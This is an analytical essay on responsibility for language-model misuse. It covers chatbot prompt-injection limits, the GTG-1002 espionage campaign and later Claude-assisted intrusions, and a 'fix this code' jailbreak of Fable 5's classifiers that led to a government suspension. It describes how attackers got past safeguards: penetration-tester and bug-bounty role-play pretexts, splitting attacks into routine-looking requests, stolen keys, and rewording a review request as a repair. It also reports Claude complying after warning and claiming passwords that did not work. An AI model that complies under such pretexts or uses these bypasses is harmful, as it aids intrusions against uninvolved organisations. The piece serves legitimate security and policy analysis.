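None of these limits requires a better model, and most of them depend on facts that only the deployer has. OpenAI does not know what a shop charged for a table or who bought it. If responsibility should go to whoever could have prevented the harm most easily, the deployer should bear it in all four cases, at least where it wrote or chose the surrounding software. For the same reason, it would be odd to excuse a business because an attacker was dishonest.

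David C is much less enthusiastic about filters that look for known attack phrases, which attackers can evade by rewording. He recommends marking outside text so that the model is less likely to follow instructions in it, and recording what the model tries to do with its tools. An attacker usually needs several attempts to succeed, so a series of refused requests can give the deployer an early warning. If a business can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

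Human staff can be tricked too, as the security researcher Ian Goldin pointed out to Krebs on Security. This is a reason to limit what a chatbot can do. Companies already assume that callers will sometimes talk a new employee into something, and many require a supervisor to approve large refunds. A business that would not let a trainee refund $2,000 without approval has little reason to let a chatbot do it.

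The argument has two weaknesses. First, limits on tools don't control what a model writes, so a chatbot with no tools can still promise a refund that the business doesn't offer. A deployer can reduce this risk by having the chatbot show fixed, approved text when someone asks about prices or refunds, but this removes much of the benefit of using a model. Second, restricting an agent also makes it less useful. An email assistant is useful because it can read strangers' messages, send replies and open its owner's files. If its privileges drop to a stranger's whenever it reads a stranger's message, as David C recommends, it becomes safer but will need its owner's help with much of its work.

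### What deployers cannot measure or repair

Deployers can reply that vendors sold them these systems as ready for the work. Fullpath advertises its chatbot for "complex financing questions" and live inventory information. The dealer in Watsonville had bought a finished product and probably could not write its instructions or test the model. After the prank, it was Fullpath that published statistics from the conversations and changed the software.

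It is unclear who deployed the chatbot. The AI Incident Database lists General Motors, OpenAI and Fullpath as the alleged developers, and General Motors, the dealer and ChatGPT as the alleged deployers. General Motors told The Autopian that individual dealers sign up for such tools themselves, which suggests that it belongs in neither list. The best answer is probably Fullpath, which built the chatbot and had the dealer as its customer. Much of the case against deployers is a case against companies like Fullpath, which have the engineers and can see what happens across all their customers' websites.

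Microsoft's role in Copilot Studio is harder to separate from the deployer's, because Microsoft supplies the building tool, the connections to business data and the permission settings. Tenable stresses that any employee can build an agent with the product, even without training as a developer. Its researchers had chosen the tool named "get item" over "get items" so that customers would see only one booking at a time. An office worker who did the same would reasonably believe that he had restricted the agent. David C has noticed that even many security specialists with experience of web applications misunderstand prompt injection, and some courses on building AI systems leave it out.

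A deployer also cannot repair the model, and has trouble finding out how vulnerable it is. It can pay for a test, but the result applies to one version, which the provider of a hosted model may later replace. Public comparisons help only a little. FAR.AI's leaderboard, for example, covers only weapons and cyberattacks, while a shop wants to know how often customers can talk the model into a false refund. A model that does well on the leaderboard may still be easy to talk into one.

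The history of SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a website reaches its database as a command, supports part of this reply. David C recalls that such attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. They are now rare because a decade of breaches led to better defaults and methods. Toolmakers made the safe method the easy one, so the owners of small websites did not all have to become security experts. Copilot Studio could similarly restrict a customer-facing agent to the signed-in customer's records and lock fields such as prices by default. LangChain could have shipped a calculator that did only arithmetic.

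The reply shifts a good deal of responsibility, mostly to the companies that supply the tools around the model. It is less convincing as an excuse for a deployer that knew how to set a limit and did not do so. A business can cap refunds without knowing how often the model fails, and not knowing gives it more reason to set the cap low. The reply is strongest where no such cap is available, as with false statements to customers. In those cases the deployer depends on the model's reliability, and a provider or vendor that advertised the model for that purpose should answer for the advertisement, whatever duties the law adds.

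### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a shop's assistant can pay refunds with no check except a maximum amount, that a prompt meant to bypass the assistant's instructions succeeds 2% of the time, and that someone makes 50 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

Now suppose the provider improves the model and halves the success rate to 1%. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts falls to 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Halving the rate therefore cuts the attacker's chance by less than half, and he can get back to 64% with about 100 attempts.

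The shop can also change how much money a successful attacker gets. In the table, the attacker always asks for the largest refund allowed and stops once he is paid. When refunds need approval, an employee reviews each request and is assumed to approve one fraudulent request in 20. The average loss is the chance that one of the attacker's attempts succeeds, multiplied by the amount of the refund.

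| Arrangement | Loss if the attacker gets paid | Average loss at a 2% success rate | Average loss at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,272 | $790 |
| Refunds up to $2,000, with approval | $2,000 | $98 | $49 |
| Refunds up to $20 | $20 | $13 | $8 |

With the $2,000 limit, the provider's improvement saves the shop $482 on average. Lowering the limit to $20 saves $1,259 without improving the model. To match that by training alone, the provider would have to cut the success rate from one in 50 to about one in 7,800. Requiring an employee's approval also saves far more than halving the success rate, even though the employee makes mistakes.

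A success rate of 1% or 2% is plausible. Fullpath's figures imply that about 1% of attempts to make its chatbot say silly things succeeded, though many people with different aims made those attempts. Assuming that attempts are independent is less realistic. Wording that works once will probably work again, so a limit of $20 per refund is of little use if an attacker can claim a hundred refunds. The limit has to apply to each order or each customer. The shop also needs a daily ceiling on total refunds, because people share successful prompts, as they did with DAN, and a thousand people who each take $20 cost it $20,000.

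These controls can delay refunds for honest customers. With a $20 limit, someone who returns a $300 chair cannot get an automatic refund, and employees who review hundreds of requests a day may start to approve them without reading them. A sensible shop would probably pay small refunds automatically and send larger ones to an employee, setting the threshold according to how much fraud it can afford and how long its customers will wait.

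The harm from stolen data is harder to limit in this way, because a deployer cannot cap the damage from a leaked medical record at $20. The deployer can deny the model access to records it does not need, which would have been enough in Tenable's test. An assistant that has to read private files and strangers' messages in the same task is harder to protect. The deployer can require the assistant's owner to approve every outgoing message, but then the assistant saves him little work. If he checks fewer messages, he relies more on the model's resistance to attack, which only the provider can improve.

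## Role-play in a real espionage campaign

A deployer can limit a model's tools but may choose not to. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers had built its model Claude into a system for breaking into computer networks. The hackers were both deployer and user, and they had given Claude its tools for that purpose.

Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into "a handful". The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Anthropic did not name them.

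The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs, and connected it to ordinary open-source security tools. After an operator chose a target, several copies of Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. They then collected passwords, copied data and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service. People approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In a shorter summary with the same title, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six such decisions in each campaign and that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

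One of Anthropic's automated monitoring systems flagged the campaign, and its staff then investigated. In sworn testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, said Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. He said it spent the next ten days tracing the operation, closing accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. Anthropic also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks.

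Closing the accounts ended the group's use of Claude but not necessarily the break-ins. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to victims' networks on to other teams, who could have stayed inside without Claude. Notifying the victims therefore mattered at least as much as closing the accounts.

### A false role for the user

Anthropic wrote that "the key was role-play". The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be using Claude for defensive testing. According to Anthropic's summary, they also told Claude that it worked for such a firm. They split the attack into small tasks that looked routine, and Graham testified that they spread these across many accounts.

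The GTG-1002 operators posed as penetration testers instead of trying to override Claude's rules, as users of DAN prompts do. Companies pay penetration testers to attack their networks and report the weaknesses, and a tester differs from a criminal hacker mainly in having the owner's permission. Helping the operators would have been right if their story had been true, but Claude could not check for that permission in a chat.

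This kind of persona jailbreak is probably harder to prevent than DAN, because a model that refused everyone who claimed to test security would be useless to real testers. Activation capping might not help much either. Lu and colleagues found that consultants were very close to the default assistant character, so a model playing a security consultant for a dishonest client may hardly have moved away from that default.

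Splitting up the work defeats a different safeguard, the classifier that judges one request at a time. Each request looks like something security staff do every day, such as scanning a network or checking some passwords. The malicious pattern appears only when someone looks at many requests together, and in this case across many accounts.

At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner told Graham that a request to find vulnerabilities should trigger an instant flag, since the person asking might want to exploit them. That rule would also flag every honest tester, though the flag could still be useful as one signal among several.

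The pretext still worked the following spring. A May 2026 New York Times article, republished in The Spokesman-Review as *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, reports that the security firm LayerX got Claude to attack a network by saying in a few sentences that it was a test. LayerX had told Anthropic about the loophole weeks earlier, but it was still open. Anthropic's spokeswoman replied that Claude has many layers of protection and that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". That fairly describes the GTG-1002 campaign, in which monitoring detected attacks that the model's training had failed to prevent, but only after the group had got into several networks.

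### What the critics doubted

Anthropic published no technical indicators of the attack, such as web domains or digital fingerprints of malicious files. Security companies usually publish these when they report an attack so that others can search their own networks for traces. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security specialist known as djnn, who complained that little in the report was verifiable and that it did not even name the attackers' tools. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published indicators with its report on a suspected Chinese group that used language models.

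Graham partly answered this criticism in December, when he testified that Anthropic had collected the indicators and shared them with partners, including other AI developers. He also said the company blamed China because of the group's hidden network infrastructure, its targets, and its operators' hours, which followed the Chinese working day, with breaks for lunch and Chinese national holidays. This is more detail than Anthropic had published in November, but outsiders still cannot check it. The company has since changed its practice, and its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes indicators for several of the groups it describes.

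Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" in order to have open-source models regulated out of existence. Anthropic did stand to gain from the story, which advertised Claude's abilities and which Graham used in Congress to argue for restricting China's access to advanced chips. LeCun wasn't neutral either, since Meta had released open models of its own. Anthropic was also admitting that a lie had got past its safeguards, which a company would be unlikely to invent about its own product.

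The claim that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work deserves more scepticism. Anthropic could see what the group did with Claude, but not what its members did elsewhere, such as building the attack system or studying the targets. Its full report gives the figure as a share of "tactical operations", while the summary gives it as a share of the whole campaign. In the full report's two worked examples, Claude worked for between one and six hours, and an operator spent between two and 20 minutes reviewing the results. That puts the human share of the time between about 1% and 14%, not counting preparation.

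Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic itself reported these errors and called them an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It also corrected its summary a day after publication, having first given the request rate as "thousands of requests per second". At the peak of the attack, Claude made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

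Academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* disagreed about how much this matters. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen saw "a hybrid model" in which people directed advanced automation, and thought existing scripts could achieve similar efficiency. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed that the attacks themselves were trivial but thought it significant that the AI largely coordinated them. Even the House Committee on Homeland Security, which called Anthropic to testify, used milder language than the company. Its *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) refers to an "AI-assisted, partially autonomous" operation.

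The exact percentage matters little to the question of responsibility. Even if Claude did only half the work, the attackers still used a false story to get a commercial model to help them break into the networks of organisations that had no part in the conversation. The public evidence for this comes almost entirely from Anthropic. I find it credible because a company representative repeated it under oath and parts of it embarrass the company, but an account from one of the victims would be much stronger.

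### Later attacks

A second case comes from a source other than Anthropic. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, reported that someone broke into at least nine Mexican public bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. According to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026), the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including 195 million citizen records. That figure counts records rather than people, since Mexico's population is roughly 130 million.

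The attacker again used a false role. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* reports that he told Claude he was looking for flaws to earn a bug bounty and asked it to act like a hacker. Security writer Bruce Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report that Claude at first warned the attacker about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in a significant evolution in offensive capability* says Gambit attributed the whole operation to a single person.

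This weakens one of Anthropic's excuses. Graham told Congress that GTG-1002 was a highly resourced effort to get around the company's safeguards, and the group's hidden network and many accounts support that. But the lie needed few resources. One person used much the same lie about three months after Anthropic discovered the first campaign, and this time Claude even noticed that something was wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating Gambit's claims, which suggests that an outside company, rather than Anthropic's own monitoring, uncovered the full extent of the attack.

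People also use false descriptions for purposes other than hacking. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic who had Claude score radio staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude objected to the political criteria, he gave them neutral names and kept the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention jailbreaks by Russian cybercriminals, and reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons.

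Some attackers also hide behind other people's accounts. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that he had gained internal access to at least 14. He ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, which are codes that let a customer's software use the model at the customer's expense. Anthropic says little about how he got Claude to cooperate, so the case is better evidence of criminal demand for Claude than of jailbreaking. Stolen keys do make misuse harder for the provider to stop, because the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer, who may be running normal work on the same key.

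This general kind of misuse is not rare. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Their users ranged from novices to serious attackers, and the count excludes anyone the company failed to notice.

### What a provider owes to people who never used its model

The GTG-1002 operators are to blame for the attacks. They lied to get help, broke Anthropic's usage policy and targeted organisations that had done nothing to them. But blaming them does little to protect the next target, since hackers who work for a foreign government rarely face a court in the countries they attack. The argument people made about DAN, that the user only got the text he asked for, also doesn't apply here.

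The victims had not agreed to Anthropic's terms and had no say in how it trained or monitored Claude. The attackers used known methods, so the victims could have made their networks harder to enter. One security professional quoted in The Stack complained that most organisations cannot even stop their staff from choosing bad passwords. Better security might have prevented some break-ins, but it would not have stopped the group from using Claude against somebody else.

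A deployer can ordinarily help prevent misuse by giving the model fewer tools or requiring approval for risky actions. GTG-1002 did require approval at several points, but only to keep the attack going as its operators wanted.

This leaves Anthropic, which ran Claude on its own computers, could compare activity across all the accounts, and could close them. A bank under attack might notice strange traffic on its own network, but it could not have known that the same group was using Claude against about 30 organisations. Graham made a similar point when he testified that Anthropic could detect and disrupt the group because the attackers had to use the company's systems.

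I think this gives the provider a duty to people outside the conversation. It earns money from a service that can seriously harm strangers, and it is often the only party that can both see the misuse and stop it. Similarly, we expect banks to watch for suspicious transfers, even though the money launderer commits the crime and most of the people harmed are not the bank's customers.

A provider can't reasonably be expected to prevent every attack, but it can look for patterns across accounts, investigate alarms quickly, warn victims and share what it learns with other companies. By Anthropic's account, it did all of this with GTG-1002, though it took almost two weeks to notice the campaign. Anthropic's handling of the attack in Mexico is harder to defend, because by then the company knew about the pretext and Claude had detected the danger.

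Monitoring for attackers intrudes on honest customers, because a provider has to examine how everyone uses its model, including security firms with confidential clients. The Spokesman-Review notes that companies have to track a great deal of activity and are reluctant to ban legitimate users. Being more cautious about false alarms gives a careful attacker more time to work.

A provider could instead check its customers' identities. A security firm can supply documents, which are harder to fake than a sentence in a chat. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its new model Claude Mythos to a small number of organisations because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Restricting access in this way removes the need to judge from a chat whether a user is telling the truth, but it shuts out independent researchers and small firms, and a thief can get around it with a stolen key. A customer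 that leaves its key in public code therefore shares some responsibility for what a thief does with it.

Whether the jailbreak was a security vulnerability in Claude depends on the definition. Graham stressed that the group had not compromised Claude's code or entered Anthropic's systems. The group stole data through weaknesses in the victims' networks, so under a narrow definition those weaknesses were the vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's broader definition, which includes violations of a security policy, Claude's acceptance of the operators' claims could also count. Under either definition, the provider's duty depends on the harm and on its ability to prevent it.

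### Could the attackers have used an open model?

Anyone can download an open model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The Spokesman-Review describes a method called Heretic that does this with very little effort, and quotes the head of an AI security company who says people can now do it from a phone. Stricter safeguards on Claude may therefore inconvenience honest testers and send criminals to open models instead of stopping them.

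GTG-1002 presumably could have used a free model in 2025, but it chose Claude even though this exposed it to Anthropic's monitoring. Graham testified that the hackers probably chose Claude because it was better at coding and at working independently. It may also have been more convenient, since they did not have to run a large model themselves. Either reason would answer the security researcher known as The Grugq, who questioned the story by asking why China's hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI.

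Later criminals went to a lot of trouble to get the same thing. Anthropic describes a market in stolen keys and a Russian-speaking group that attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. People do not usually steal something if a free substitute is just as good. However, another group sold cheap access to "Claude" and secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. If those customers didn't notice, the other model must have been good enough for at least some of their work.

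The counterclaim will probably become stronger for any particular kind of attack. Graham himself said that many available models could soon carry out a campaign like this one. Anthropic reports that attackers now use public frameworks such as PentAGI, which reproduce much of what GTG-1002 had to build. Once an open model can carry out an attack as well as Claude can, preventing Claude from doing so avoids little harm, which is why measures of a jailbreak's seriousness include capability gain. But the most capable commercial models also improve, and their providers remain responsible for whatever those models can do that the open ones cannot.

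A provider that discovers an attack on its own service should stop it and warn the victims, even if an open model would have served the attacker just as well. Nobody can do this when the attacker runs the model on his own computer, which is a real drawback of driving attackers away from commercial models. It is also a reason for providers to invest in detection as well as refusals. If a model refuses at once, the attacker may switch to another, but a provider that notices and investigates him can find the organisations he has already broken into.

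## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 campaign after the hackers had entered several networks. In June 2026, the US government acted at a much earlier stage, against a jailbreak that researchers had found in testing. Its order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer three days after their release. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that this appeared to be the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

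### How Fable 5's safeguards work

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Fable 5 was for everyone, while only a small number of organisations could use Mythos 5, as part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity project. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities, so its safeguards had to keep the public from using them.

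Classifiers check each request to Fable 5, and the reply, for signs of dangerous work in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If they flag something, the request normally goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and the user gets a notice. *Behold Mythos!* adds that Fable 5 can be set to refuse such requests instead. Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests and later analyzes patterns of misuse, for which it keeps customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic says the classifiers act in less than 5% of sessions, as reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. They hand over so much security work that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, according to Anthropic's technical documentation.

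The hard part is deciding which requests to flag, since defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing and developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a vulnerability.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find.
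- **Benign use**, such as debugging, or fixing simple or already identified flaws.

Anthropic wants to block the first two categories, but classifiers make mistakes, especially on borderline requests. The company therefore blocks any request that does not look very clearly safe, including many low-risk requests and some benign ones. Anthropic calls this extra range of blocked requests the "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

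A wide margin stops mostly honest users. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every million sessions come from attackers, and that the classifiers flag 99% of those and 5% of the rest. They would flag 99 attacker sessions and about 50,000 honest ones, or roughly 500 honest sessions for each attacker session. The honest users still get an answer from Opus 4.8, so each mistake does them little harm, but they are paying for a better model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

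Anthropic can also use the margin to sort jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets a blocked request past the classifiers, but the request was in the safety margin and was probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one thing that Anthropic does want to block, such as a working exploit for a particular kind of flaw. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of such things, and would give a Fable 5 user something close to Mythos 5.

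Nobody had found a universal jailbreak before the release. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* quotes Anthropic as saying that a bug bounty had produced none in over 1,000 hours of testing and that outside testers had also failed to find one. However, i-SCOOP's *Claude Fable 5* notes that the UK's AISI made early progress towards one in a brief testing period. Anthropic expected that someone would probably find one eventually.

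### The Amazon report

The jailbreak that reached the government came from researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Anthropic showed the researchers' paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper.

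By her account, the researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, added new code with flaws they had planted, and asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. They then turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs, in several partly manual steps. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate weaknesses in someone else's software. Anthropic later added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

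Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies had raised concerns by the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met White House officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that President Trump approved the decision to restrict access.

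Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions. The statement suggests that officials approached Amazon, but Axios's sources said Amazon called the officials. Kahn found it unclear why Amazon had tested Fable 5 or when it first told Anthropic about the results.

### The order of 12 June

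At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

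The order did not mention American customers, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order also applied to the company's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Export controls were an unusual tool for this. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department had long held that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or its source code, is not an export. The letter relied partly on a rule about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave that concern some factual basis, but it found no precedent for using the rule against every foreign person in every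 country. One of Anthropic's customers soon sued to overturn the order.

### The administration's reasons

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and formerly the administration's AI czar, gave the fullest public defence of the order the next day. In a post on X, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the cyber capabilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" after Amodei declined. He said the administration wanted to lift them once the company had patched the jailbreak.

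Sacks rejected Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was not serious. He argued that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly dismiss as minor a bypass that let people operate the weapon. This is a fair point about the company's rhetoric, and Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 supports the premise. But the conclusion follows only if the bypass really let people use the model as a cyberweapon. A technique that gets Fable 5 to repair known flaws may leave its other safeguards working.

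Sacks's account is also second-hand. He introduced it as "what I believe to be true" after conversations with people inside and outside government. An official gave Axios a similar account of the refusal, saying the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

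These versions are compatible on the main point, since Anthropic never claimed to have agreed to withdraw Fable 5. They differ on whether Anthropic had a reasonable chance to fix the model. No company could train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes. Anthropic could probably have sent many more coding requests to Opus 4.8 as a temporary measure, but neither side has publicly said whether they discussed this.

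Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, testified in July before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns, but said of the order, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said it was based on the department's evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When a member asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Other departments had not reviewed the decision, and Kessler said the law did not require such a review.

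Kessler's explanation helps explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which Sacks's explanation leaves unclear. Approved users of Mythos 5 could already use its cyber capabilities without a jailbreak, so if the jailbreak was the only problem, there was little reason to restrict that model. Restricting both models makes more sense if officials worried about who could reach the underlying model. Tom's Hardware also cites a report by the news site Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak with the company.

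On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for the evidence. In a letter published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked which technical evaluations the department had relied on, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. These are the right questions, and Kessler answered few of them when testifying a month later.

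### Anthropic's reply and the evidence for it

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same evening, said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It disagreed that this justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard would require every leading developer to stop releasing models, because every safeguard in the industry has some narrow jailbreak.

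Anthropic published more detail on 30 June. In its tests, many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much smaller and cheaper than Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed nothing unique to Mythos and was a minor jailbreak.

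Several parts of this depend on the company's word.

| Anthropic's claim | Support from others |
|---|---|
| Weaker models can find the same vulnerabilities | Moussouris, who read the paper, agrees |
| Every model tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration | Anthropic's word alone |
| CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and thought both extraordinarily strong | Anthropic's word alone, though the department that runs CAISI did lift the controls |
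| The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic's word alone |
| No one had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June | FAR.AI also found none in its July tests |

Moussouris's account is useful because she has long experience of both vulnerability reports and export controls, and she said that Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison. But Anthropic chose her, and her descriptions of the jailbreak are not entirely consistent. She wrote on her company's website that asking a model to fix bugs and test the repairs "is not a guardrail bypass". However, she told TechCrunch, in an interview that appears in Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models*, that the method in the paper "is a guardrail bypass technique" and that such a technique is unnecessary with other models because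 they answer the direct question.

Both statements can be true. Repairing code is legitimate work that Anthropic meant to allow, but the researchers used it to get information that Fable 5 had just refused to give. The classifier presumably recognised the wording of a security review but missed the same task when it was described differently. The safeguard therefore failed, even if it was blocking something harmless.

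The exploit demonstration is harder to call "minor". Anthropic classifies exploit development as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 is supposed to block, and the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Judged by the type of task, the jailbreak went beyond the safety margin in at least that case. Anthropic can call it minor because much weaker models could do the same, so an attacker gained nothing. That is a reasonable way to judge the danger, but it doesn't determine which category the request belonged to.

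Anthropic's comparison also has a limit that the company does not discuss. The flaws in the Amazon report were easy to find, so the comparison does not show what would happen if someone used the same technique on complicated code with a flaw that only Mythos could spot. Publicly known vulnerabilities are an especially easy test, because they may have appeared in a model's training data. To settle the matter, someone would have to try the technique on hard, unpublished flaws and compare Fable 5's results with those of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic may have done this, since it states flatly that the technique exposed no Mythos-level capability, but the tests it describes used only the flaws in the report.

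### What outside security experts thought

Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief now at the AI security start-up Corridor, organised an open letter asking for the controls to be lifted. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that it was addressed to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. The signatories argued that models like Mythos are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the jailbreak had only enabled ordinary code review. By 16 June, nearly 150 security leaders had signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

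The number of signatures is evidence that security professionals value these models, but not that the jailbreak was harmless. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper.

There is also some tension in their argument. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos called it "absolutely foolish" to shut down "our best capabilities" while China stockpiled vulnerabilities. But if other models are nearly as good, defenders could switch for a few weeks without much harm. Those who used Fable 5 for security work were often already getting answers from Opus 4.8, which stayed available. The Glasswing organisations that lost Mythos 5 had a much stronger complaint, because they lost abilities they could not get elsewhere and the jailbreak had nothing to do with how they used Mythos 5.

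Stamos's point about precedent is stronger. If being able to find flaws in code makes a model a security risk, every good coding model is one. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. But based on public descriptions, the Amazon demonstration did not surpass that bar either.

### The fix and the return

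The government relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June, it let a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed offline for several more days, even though it had more safeguards. This order was sensible because the government knew who the Mythos 5 users were.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that his department had worked closely with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5". According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively detect and address security risks. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to test future models and their safeguards.

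The main technical change was a new classifier trained on the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The second claim matters as much as the first, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. The 99% figure covers only the technique in the report, not other harmless-sounding descriptions of the same work.

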